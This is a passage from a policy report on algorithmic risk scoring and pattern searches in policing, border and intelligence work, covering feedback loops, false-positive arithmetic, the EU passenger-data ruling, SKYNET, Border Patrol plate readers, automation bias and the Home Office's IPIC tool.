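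Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a synthetic population of the city with a national survey of drug use to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly, but police records of drug crime were concentrated in poorer, mostly non-white areas. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on those records, it repeatedly chose the same areas. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When they assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, the algorithm rated crime as increasingly likely in the places it had already chosen.

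In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained why this happens with a simple model. An urn holds red and black balls, with each colour standing for one of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its colour eventually makes up nearly all the balls, so nearly all patrols go there. If the crime rates are equal, the outcome depends on the starting mix and on luck in the early draws.

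Ensign and colleagues also found that if the police give less weight to crimes they discover in places they patrol often, the urn settles at the true ratio of crime between the neighbourhoods. Including crimes reported by residents slows the runaway effect but does not eliminate it.

Both simulations concern places, and they apply most clearly to offences such as drug dealing that police find by looking for them. Victims report most of the burglaries and robberies that police record, whether or not a patrol is nearby. But a 2021 simulation by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues, based on survey data from Bogotá, showed that differences in how often victims report crime can also distort a forecast and leave some districts with too little policing.

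A field experiment in Los Angeles is better evidence of what officers do. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler asked in 2018 whether predictive policing leads to biased arrests. The police had randomly alternated between patrol locations chosen by an algorithm and by human analysts. The racial and ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, but the random assignment makes their result hard to dismiss. The experiment only compared the two methods, however, so both could share the same bias if the analysts were already sending officers to the wrong places.

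Arrest records may be less distorted for serious violence than for drugs. In a 2021 report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, Allen Beck compared arrests with victims' descriptions of their attackers in a national survey. Black and white people were arrested for serious non-fatal violence roughly in proportion to their share of offenders. This national comparison cannot rule out bias in any particular force, but it suggests that a list based on violent offences will usually be less distorted than one that also counts drug arrests or police stops.

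The racial makeup of Chicago's list shows how hard the evidence can be to interpret. Filter cites a Chicago Sun-Times investigation that found 85 per cent of the people with the highest scores were African American, in a city whose population was about 30 per cent Black. Biased arrests could explain some of this, but most of Chicago's homicide victims are also Black, so even an accurate forecast of victims would be heavily skewed. The skew may direct help to those who need it if the police use such a list to offer protection, but if they use it to find suspects, its mistakes mostly harm Black residents. The fifth version also counted arrests for drugs, weapons and violence, so an arrest the list helped cause could raise the person's next score.

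V100 partly avoids this loop, because victims or witnesses had identified the suspect in about 80 per cent of the offence reports in the early analysis. The Metropolitan Police nonetheless concedes in an equality assessment, *VAWG 100* (2024), that the data it uses to select suspects is "biased / disproportional". The project also generates new records, because officers are asked, in a note on the national police computer, to write an intelligence report on every interaction with a person on the list. V100's score does not use these reports, but the force is planning a second, predictive project. If that project counted intelligence reports, as HART did, men could score highly because they had been on the first list.

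### What to check before approving a list

A reviewer should first ask how the agency will act on the list, and what will happen to a person on it who would never have offended. If the agency cannot answer, it is not ready to rank anyone. The answer should be in a written policy that limits who can see the scores and what they may use them for. Chicago let every officer see its scores, and some arrest reports included them.

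The agency should next test the tool against outcomes that depend as little as possible on where officers patrol, such as hospital admissions for stab wounds or victims' reports. It should treat an arrest that led to a conviction differently from one that did not, as the Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended. The inspector general accepted that waiting for the courts would delay the scores, so a recent arrest may have to count provisionally.

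Test results should come from recent cases that the designers did not use to build the tool, and should give precision and recall at the cut-off staff will use. The agency should compare the tool with a simple alternative, such as ranking people by their number of violent convictions. If a complicated model does little better, the simple rule is preferable because it is cheaper to maintain and easier to explain. The reviewer should also check how often people from different ethnic groups and areas are listed but do not go on to offend, and how the ranking changes when the designers remove predictors such as postcodes, drug arrests and intelligence reports.

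Showing that the visits work is harder, because when a visit prevents an attack, the correct prediction behind it looks wrong. The fairest test would be random selection. In the invented force, staff could visit a random half of the top 400 people and compare the two halves. The force has too few staff to visit everyone, so the test need not reduce the number of visits. The 400 include 45 future offenders, so about 22 would fall into each half. If visits prevented a fifth of the attacks, the force might count 18 offenders in the visited half and 22 in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. To tell whether the visits worked, several forces would have to pool their results, or one would have to continue the test for years.

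The agency needs to own or have secure access to the model, pay for someone who can explain and update it, and set a date when scores expire. It should also plan how to shut the list down. When Chicago ended its programme, the inspector general told the police to delete the scores from their databases, remove references to them from standing orders and make sure outside agencies could no longer see them.

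## Searching for people the agency does not yet know

A search for unknown people begins with everyone in a dataset, such as every air passenger or every driver on a motorway, whereas Chicago's list and HART began with people the police had already arrested. The Australian official who wanted to run a pattern drawn from past terrorists across every agency's systems said no agency could do it yet. By then, American intelligence analysts had tried something similar on 55 million phones in Pakistan.

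### Written patterns and trained models

An agency can have its analysts study past cases, decide what they had in common and turn this into search criteria. For drug couriers, the criteria might be a ticket bought in cash the day before departure, a stay of less than 48 hours and no checked luggage. Software then picks out every passenger who meets them. EU countries can screen air passengers this way, and the European Commission, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023), intended the criteria to find criminals and terrorists who are "as of yet, not known" to the police. Analysts can explain why such a rule picked a passenger, and can drop a rule that works badly. But the rule covers only what the analysts noticed, and couriers who guess it can avoid being picked, for example by checking in a suitcase.

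Analysts can instead train a model on examples of known targets and of ordinary people. The software finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups. It can weigh dozens of features at once and may find combinations that no analyst would have thought of.

Training a model to find targets requires many known examples. HART's designers could draw on years of custody records, whereas an agency looking for terrorists may have a dozen known cases. With so few, some features will separate the targets from everyone else by coincidence. If five of the twelve bought their phones in the same town, the model may flag people from that town. The known cases are also the ones the agency caught, so a model trained on them will pick out people who make the same mistakes.

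The shortage of known cases also makes testing less reliable. If an agency holds back ten known cases during training and the finished tool finds nine, the agency could report a recall of 90 per cent. But with only ten cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 55 per cent to almost 100. If all ten belonged to one network and had similar habits, the test is weaker still, because a tool that finds one of them will probably find the rest. Analysts who write criteria by hand also generalise from a few cases, but their uncertainty is harder to see because often nobody has calculated a figure.

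### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose an agency uses a tool to search 50 million travellers, of whom 500 are real targets, and the tool performs exactly as its designers promise. It catches 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 50,000 | 49,949,500 | 49,999,500 |
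| Total | 50,450 | 49,949,550 | 50,000,000 |

Only 450 of the tool's 50,450 flags are right, a precision of under 1 per cent. Raising recall to 100 per cent would add only 50 correct flags. For half of the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one innocent traveller in 111,000, instead of one in 1,000.

Before the search, the odds that any given traveller is a target are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the tool's recall divided by its false positive rate, which here is 90 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent, or 900. The odds after a flag are therefore about 1 to 111, which is much higher than before but still far too low to justify an arrest.

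Officers could then check each flagged traveller against information the tool did not use, such as customs records or reports from informants. If this check confirms 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent, it multiplies the odds that a flagged traveller is a real target by 90, and nearly half of the travellers it confirms are real targets. The agency could also start with fewer people. The table compares several versions of the search.

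| Search | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 450 | 50,000 | 0.9% | 50 |
| Tool, then an independent check | 405 | 500 | 45% | 95 |
| Tool, then a check that repeats half of its mistakes | 405 | 25,000 | 1.6% | 95 |
| Tool on 200,000 travellers who include 300 of the targets | 270 | 200 | 57% | 230 |
| Tool on a random tenth of all travellers | 45 | 5,000 | 0.9% | 455 |

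The check achieves little unless it is independent. An officer who opens the same booking and finds the same cash payment and short stay suspicious has mostly repeated the tool's analysis, and will wrongly suspect the same innocent travellers.

Similarly, narrowing the population improves precision only if it is based on real information. Picking a smaller group of travellers at random leaves precision unchanged. In the fourth row, the agency might have narrowed its search to 200,000 travellers because a seized phone showed that a network uses three particular routes. If that lead were wrong and only ten of those travellers were targets, the tool would flag nine targets and about 200 innocent people, and precision would fall to about 4 per cent.

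These figures are based on screening each traveller once. Agencies usually screen every trip, and errors are not spread evenly among travellers. A nurse who works in one country and cares for her father in another may match a courier's pattern every weekend. A 0.1 per cent error rate can therefore mean that most people are never flagged while a few are flagged dozens of times.

### The EU ruling on passenger data

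Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking records to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the records with police databases and can test them against criteria that staff have set. The Belgian civil liberties group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's version of the law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case (C-817/19) in June 2022.

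According to figures available to the Court, staff who manually reviewed the results in 2018 and 2019 rejected at least five out of every six people the software had identified, so its precision was at most about 17 per cent. That is far better than in the invented example, but the figure combines matches against databases with matches against criteria. The criteria alone were probably less precise, because someone who merely fits a pattern is much less likely to be worth examining than someone whose details match a warrant.

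Even database matches contain many mistakes. Germany processed the data of about 153 million passengers in 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*. Database comparisons produced 207,409 hits, but staff passed on only about 90,000 of them after review. According to heise online's *BKA*, the results included 1,525 arrests and 2,363 cases of police observation or covert surveillance. But nobody had evaluated the outcomes of 67,059 data transfers that came from searches for objects.

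According to eucrim's summary, the Commission argued that the system did not trouble honest travellers because only a small fraction of passengers' data reached law enforcement. This shows that most travellers escape attention, but not that the system picks out the right people. The tool in the invented example also flags only about one traveller in a thousand, and 99 per cent of those flags are wrong.

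The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It accepted that the mistakes limited the system's usefulness but did not make it useless, since the system had already helped identify passengers who posed a risk. However, the Court held that the system's suitability essentially depended on the human check that follows a match.

It therefore required staff to review every match individually and by non-automated means. They must not pass a name to the police unless the review gives grounds for reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and they must hold back results they have reason to think are discriminatory. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the units must document their work. The police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

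The Court also restricted what goes into the search. Units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert. The criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and must not disadvantage people, even indirectly, because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion. Staff must update the criteria based on experience to reduce false positives. A member state may screen every flight within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, it must select routes, travel patterns or airports for which it has specific indications. This limits the search to a narrower population, like the one in the table.

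The most debated part of the ruling concerns machine learning. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this word excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that such systems are opaque. If nobody can tell why a program picked a passenger, the reviewer cannot properly check the match and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court.

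The Court did not directly address a model that learns from past cases and is then fixed and approved by staff before use. Such a model cannot change its own criteria, so the wording of the ban arguably does not cover it. The Court's reason for the ban may still apply, because a fixed model can be as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. An agency using a fixed model would be safer with a simple one whose workings a reviewer could read and test. The agency would also have to show which features led to each match.

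Rules requiring staff to review matches do not guarantee good criteria. The European Commission (2020) reported that every member state required staff to verify matches, but four had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria. It also reported that some authorities tested new criteria against historical data and excluded those that produced matches outside the directive's scope. Such a test can show that a criterion is aimed at the right type of crime, but not how many innocent people it will flag.

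The Court expected passengers to be able to contest their treatment. They need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If they do, the court hearing the case must be able to see the criteria and all the evidence, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at risk.

### SKYNET and the phones of Pakistan

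The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, tried the other method, a trained model. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces classified slides from June 2012 in which NSA analysts describe their search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaida's leaders. They looked for people who used their phones as known couriers did, based on behaviour that included how often a phone moved between mobile masts. They deliberately ignored who had called whom.

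The analysts had seven known courier phones. They trained a model on six of them and a sample of ordinary phones, then tested whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this until each of the seven had been left out once. The model was a random forest, like HART. When set to miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of 100,000 randomly chosen phones.

They then looked for more training examples by taking phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and keeping the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent, but the method still missed half of the couriers.

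The analysts meant to search about 55 million phones, so both rates, though low, would produce thousands of false flags. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that at 0.18 per cent, the model would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones. At 0.008 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 4,400. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers (an invented number), the better model would find 50 of them among about 4,450 flags, a precision of about 1 per cent.

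The rates are also unreliable. In a sample of 100,000, 0.008 per cent is eight phones, and chance could easily have made it four or fifteen. Nationwide, that range would mean anything from 2,200 to more than 8,000 wrong flags. The miss rate is based on only seven phones. On another measure, which gives a higher score when a model ranks a hidden courier near the very top, the extra training data made the results slightly worse.

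Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) repeats his remark to a reporter that "there are very few 'known terrorists' to use to train and test the model." SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* reports that he thought random forests were a good method, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the testing inadequate.

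ZME Science quotes a harsher comment, that the NSA's assessment was worthless if it had tested the model on the records used to train it. This objection is only partly justified, because the analysts held each known courier out of the training data in turn. But they did not make clear whether the 100,000 ordinary phones in the test were also in the training data. If they were, the false positive rate would look lower than it really was. Ball's point about the shortage of cases is stronger, because seven phones are a small sample however the model is tested.

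The slides do contain some evidence that the model worked. Of the 55 million phones, the 500 it scored highest included 21 already under NSA surveillance, whereas a random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts concluded that they were on the right track. The model had evidently learned something about which phones interested the NSA, but being under surveillance does not make someone a courier. The analysts also reported "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns", meaning phones the NSA was not yet watching. Each could have been a discovery or a mistake, and the travel patterns were weak evidence either way because the model had been trained to pick out phones with such patterns.

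Among phones taken to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan. The analysts noted on the slide that he worked for the news network Al Jazeera. A journalist who covers militant groups may well travel much as their couriers do, which would make the two hard to tell apart.

*The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, an Ars Technica article, quoted a former director of the NSA and CIA as saying "we kill people based on metadata" and suggested that many of those people may have been innocent. But the slides describe an experiment with preliminary results, and they do not show that anyone ordered a strike because of a score.

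Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes this reply and considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets on its own, since analysts and commanders probably used such results as one of several sources. Zaidan sued the US government, alleging that he had been put on a kill list because of SKYNET. In 2018 a federal judge called that claim "mere speculation", Courthouse News reports. She was deciding whether his complaint alleged enough facts to proceed, so her ruling does not establish how the government used the scores.

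The reply persuasively rebuts the claim that SKYNET killed thousands of people. It does not answer the criticism of the testing, and it makes it crucial that the other sources are independent of the score. If an informant names a man who also scores highly, the tip and the score together are much stronger evidence than either alone. But if analysts start watching him because of his score and then interpret his movements as a courier's, they have used the same evidence twice.

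### The Border Patrol's plate readers

The US Border Patrol monitors drivers to find people it does not yet know. Tau and Burke (2025) investigated the programme for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, interviewing eight former officials with direct knowledge of it and reviewing thousands of pages of documents.

Cameras photograph number plates, and software converts each image into text and attaches a location. Some cameras stand far from the border, and the agency hides many of them in traffic barrels and similar equipment. It has also used plate readers run by other agencies and private companies. Over time the records show where a vehicle usually goes, which officials call its "pattern of life". An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route, and an agent then examines the flag.

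Agents have treated back-country roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious, and have looked for drivers who seem to avoid checkpoints. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick return. Smugglers may well make short trips to the border, but so do people with relatives or customers there. Most flags will be wrong unless smugglers are a substantial share of the people who make such trips.

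The Border Patrol often leaves the stop to local police. An agent passes on a tip, and an officer finds a traffic offence that justifies pulling the driver over. Joel Babb, a Texas sheriff's deputy, testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, the last because they wall off the real reason for the stop. Babb said that in his reports he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge", which acknowledged a tip without identifying its source.

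In 2022 Babb stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had spent a night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border and met a colleague before a business meeting. Deputies held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, after the Border Patrol suggested that his truck might contain contraband. He worked for a company that carries parcels to families in Mexico. A search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually gave up trying to seize the money and the truck. The company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

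American law makes such stops hard to challenge. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a stop is constitutional if the officer has good reason to believe the driver committed a traffic offence, whatever the officer's real motive. So police do not have to show that the algorithm's flag justified suspicion. Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), they need more than the traffic offence to prolong the stop. The evidence behind a flag may therefore matter if a driver challenges a long roadside search, but only if the driver learns of the flag. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its covert readers.

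EU passenger units and the Border Patrol use human review for almost opposite purposes. The EU ruling requires reviewers to find reasonable suspicion before they pass a name to the police. In a whisper stop, the police use a minor offence in place of that suspicion, and the roadside search serves as the check on the algorithm, so an innocent driver is stopped and searched before anyone discovers the mistake.

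The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, says that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the constitution govern their use. It declines to describe specific operations, citing national security. Some secrecy is justified, because smugglers who knew the patterns and camera locations could avoid them. But that risk does not explain why the agency could not publish how many vehicles it flags, how many of those police stop and how often they find anything.

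The available claims about success are inconsistent. One former agent in California said he found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. After the fruitless search of Schott's car, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing suspicious. These are three people's impressions of different stops. The agent's figure also leaves out the stops he learned from, though those stops burdened drivers too.

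If the agency counted arrests as successes, Gutierrez Lugo's case would be one of them, even though it ended without a charge.

*Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports that Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency days after the Associated Press published its investigation, asking for details and raising constitutional concerns. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Dan Goldman also questioned whether the programme was legal. Courts have generally allowed police to read plates on public roads but have restricted warrantless access to more detailed records of people's movements, such as phone location data. The legal dispute will probably depend on whether a nationwide plate database is more like reading plates on the road or more like those detailed records. Schott's lawsuit, which alleges that the stop violated his constitutional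 rights, was pending in federal court when the investigation was published.

### When a search is defensible

A search for unknown people is easiest to justify when facts about a particular crime or plot have already narrowed the population, as when police compare number plates seen near three arson attacks. German law would often require such facts before the police could search at all. Scanning everyone for people who resemble past offenders is much harder to justify, and it needs a reliable second source of information that staff can check without alerting or troubling the person flagged.

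At the precision in the invented example, an agency must act on about 111 innocent people for each real target it finds. Checking 112 bookings against a customs database might be reasonable despite the staff time, but holding 112 drivers by the road for an hour to find one smuggler would not be. A brief bag search might be justified if the one target were carrying a bomb onto an aircraft, but the agency would need better evidence for the pattern than a resemblance to a few earlier cases.

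The operator should be able to state how many known cases the pattern or model is based on, how many separate networks they came from, and which of them the designers held back for testing. A reviewer needs counts because "90 per cent recall" could mean that the tool found nine cases out of ten or 900 out of 1,000. The operator should also measure how often the tool flags people in the population it will search. A rate measured on ordinary motorists is of little use for a road where half the drivers are visiting family across the border.

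Once the tool is running, the agency should follow every flag, or a random sample of them, to a confirmed outcome. Small samples can still be informative. If staff properly investigate 300 randomly chosen flags and find no real target, the tool's precision is probably below 1 per cent. An agency can decide in advance to suspend the search if that happens. For roadside stops, the agency should compare flagged stops with similar stops that officers made without a flag, because searching enough cars will turn up some contraband however they are chosen.

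Missed targets are harder to count. If 50 are hidden among almost 50 million people the tool did not flag, even a random sample of 10,000 of those people would probably contain none. A more practical test is to check whether the tool had flagged people whom the agency catches by other means. If informants lead police to 20 couriers who had travelled through the system, the agency can look up how many the tool had flagged beforehand. Couriers whom informants betray may differ from the rest, but a tool that had flagged only two of the 20 would be hard to defend.

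The agency should also record whom it wrongly flags and how often it wrongly flags the same people, and it should delete a flag once staff have cleared the person. If a flag leads to a stop, the officer's report should disclose the flag, if necessary in a sealed part that only a judge can read. Otherwise the court cannot examine the real reason for the stop, and the agency loses a record it needs to measure how often its algorithm is wrong.

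## Making human review count

Software that looks for drug couriers by their travel patterns may keep flagging a nurse who crosses a border every weekend to care for her father, until a reviewer works out why she fits the pattern. The reviewer needs time to look beyond her booking and enough knowledge of couriers to see that she is not one. The reviewer also needs information the software did not use, such as a customs record showing that officers have already searched her and found nothing. The reviewer must also be able to dismiss the flag without being penalized for it. If dismissing it takes a written justification while confirming it takes one click, a tired reviewer will be inclined to confirm.

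These conditions depend on each other, because time and authority are little help to a reviewer who has only the booking that produced the flag. An agency that cannot provide all of them will struggle to show the "meaningful human involvement" that stops a decision from counting as solely automated under British police law.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong prompt, or to miss something because no prompt came. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors among students using a simple flight simulator in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and all had instruments they knew to be reliable. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it gave an instruction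 that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a national security setting. They showed pictures of military aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

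People with the least background in AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The differences are modest, however, and the rates combine good advice with bad, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. People who had got every practice plane wrong also switched after AI advice more often than those who had got them all right, at more than 25 per cent of the time compared with 18 per cent.

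In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Across trials with the easier planes, including many in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the survey group 9.0 per cent. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

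This is encouraging evidence for training, but the experiment cannot show that it made the difference. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, averaging 77 per cent in practice, while the public averaged 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cadets were also volunteers, and took part three years after the public did.

The cadets switched more readily when the source was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for a source still in testing), while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues had assigned right and wrong answers at random, so the "well-tested" source was no more accurate, and the description misled the people who paid attention to it. The researchers nevertheless regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. An agency that exaggerates how well it has tested a tool may therefore mislead its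 best-trained reviewers most.

Both aircraft experiments may also understate automation bias, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. In passenger screening, by contrast, an officer usually sees a name only because the software has flagged it.

Other researchers have found no automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), and people followed an algorithm no more than they did a human expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not reappear in the third experiment, whose 1,345 participants were civil servants. They took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare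 benefits, which may have made them more cautious.

A tool's accuracy can itself weaken human review, because a reviewer who has seen a long run of correct outputs has little reason to look hard at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a tool that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

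### When people reject good advice

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgement.

The West Point experiment seems to show the same failing on a large scale. The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them accept good advice. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 938 participants each had five easy rounds, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice. That makes roughly 2,080 easy rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 2,108.

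*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. An agency should therefore ask what knowledge its reviewers have that the tool lacks.

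Overrides can also be unfair. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. This made the final decisions less equal than the recommendations.

### Advice from language models

Language models give reasons with their answers, and those reasons can persuade people even when the answers are wrong. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more likely to be correct.

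Two trials with doctors show that people can rely too little or too much on such advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians difficult cases. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those who could consult it missed most of its potential benefit.

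Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite danger in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and for half of the doctors they planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, while the others scored 84.9 per cent. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

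Neither trial involved police or intelligence work, and both used models that are now well out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes, but if Lyell and Coiera are right, reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain. An agency that gives reviewers an AI summary of a case file should require them to open the original document for any fact that decides the case. That fits research cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the most effective designs make people verify an output independently and that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust.

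### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks governments rely on human review far too much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. His evidence includes judges who override risk scores in harmful ways and police who put too much trust in face-recognition matches.

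The second flaw follows from the first. Requiring human review can help a police force adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. Suppose a force knows that its face-recognition software often confuses one person with another. Without human review, it would have to fix the software or do without it. But if an officer must check every match, the force can say that the problem is under control and go ahead, even if officers accept most matches and so catch few errors. When the police arrest the wrong man, the force and the vendor can both blame the officer who checked the match.

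The main reply is that reviewers sometimes catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software display some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's history. The EU reviewers also did not simply approve the software's output, since they rejected at least five out of six passenger matches.

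The Allegheny result makes it hard to argue that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. But it does not answer Green's second point, because call workers who notice a wrong score cannot fix a tool that searches for the wrong thing or in the wrong population. The people in the West Point and Allegheny studies also had training or experience that an agency's own reviewers may lack.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve the tool through a democratic process before the agency could adopt it. Security agencies could produce the evidence by running a trial, before they buy a tool, to see whether their own reviewers catch deliberate errors. Public approval is harder when publishing the details would help smugglers or terrorists, though a parliamentary committee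 or a judge could examine the evidence in private.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to suggest which enforcement step a caseworker should consider next. The department piloted it in 2016 and since 2019 has extended it to work such as preparing people for removal and tracing those it has lost touch with. IPIC applies human-written rules and uses no machine learning. Its data includes criminal offences, markers of poor health and data from electronic tags. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that the Home Office was using it for removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers.

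Training materials released under freedom of information law show that caseworkers must give an explanation for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving recommendations because it is less work. Caseworkers also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) adds that whoever rejects a recommendation must make sure IPIC does not take in the case again for the same recommendation.

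The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's answer that IPIC only recommends which case to work on, not whether to grant an application or bail. The department encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main casework system to start it. The department also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year.

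If so, accepting may take more work than rejecting. But entering the next step is part of a caseworker's normal job, whereas explaining a rejection is extra work, and a manager may question the explanation. Reasons for rejection can reveal a faulty rule, so the Home Office could keep requiring them and remove the imbalance by also asking staff who accept a recommendation to record what they checked. The time limits are harder to defend. Acceptance is more likely to lead to someone's detention or removal, so caseworkers should have at least as long to reverse an acceptance as to reverse a rejection.

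The ICO accepted the Home Office's account that IPIC does not make automated decisions. However, it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents, and did not examine how caseworkers behave. In August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to investigate IPIC under data protection law, and no ruling appears to have followed. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report published for the Open Rights Group in October, still calls the tool opaque.

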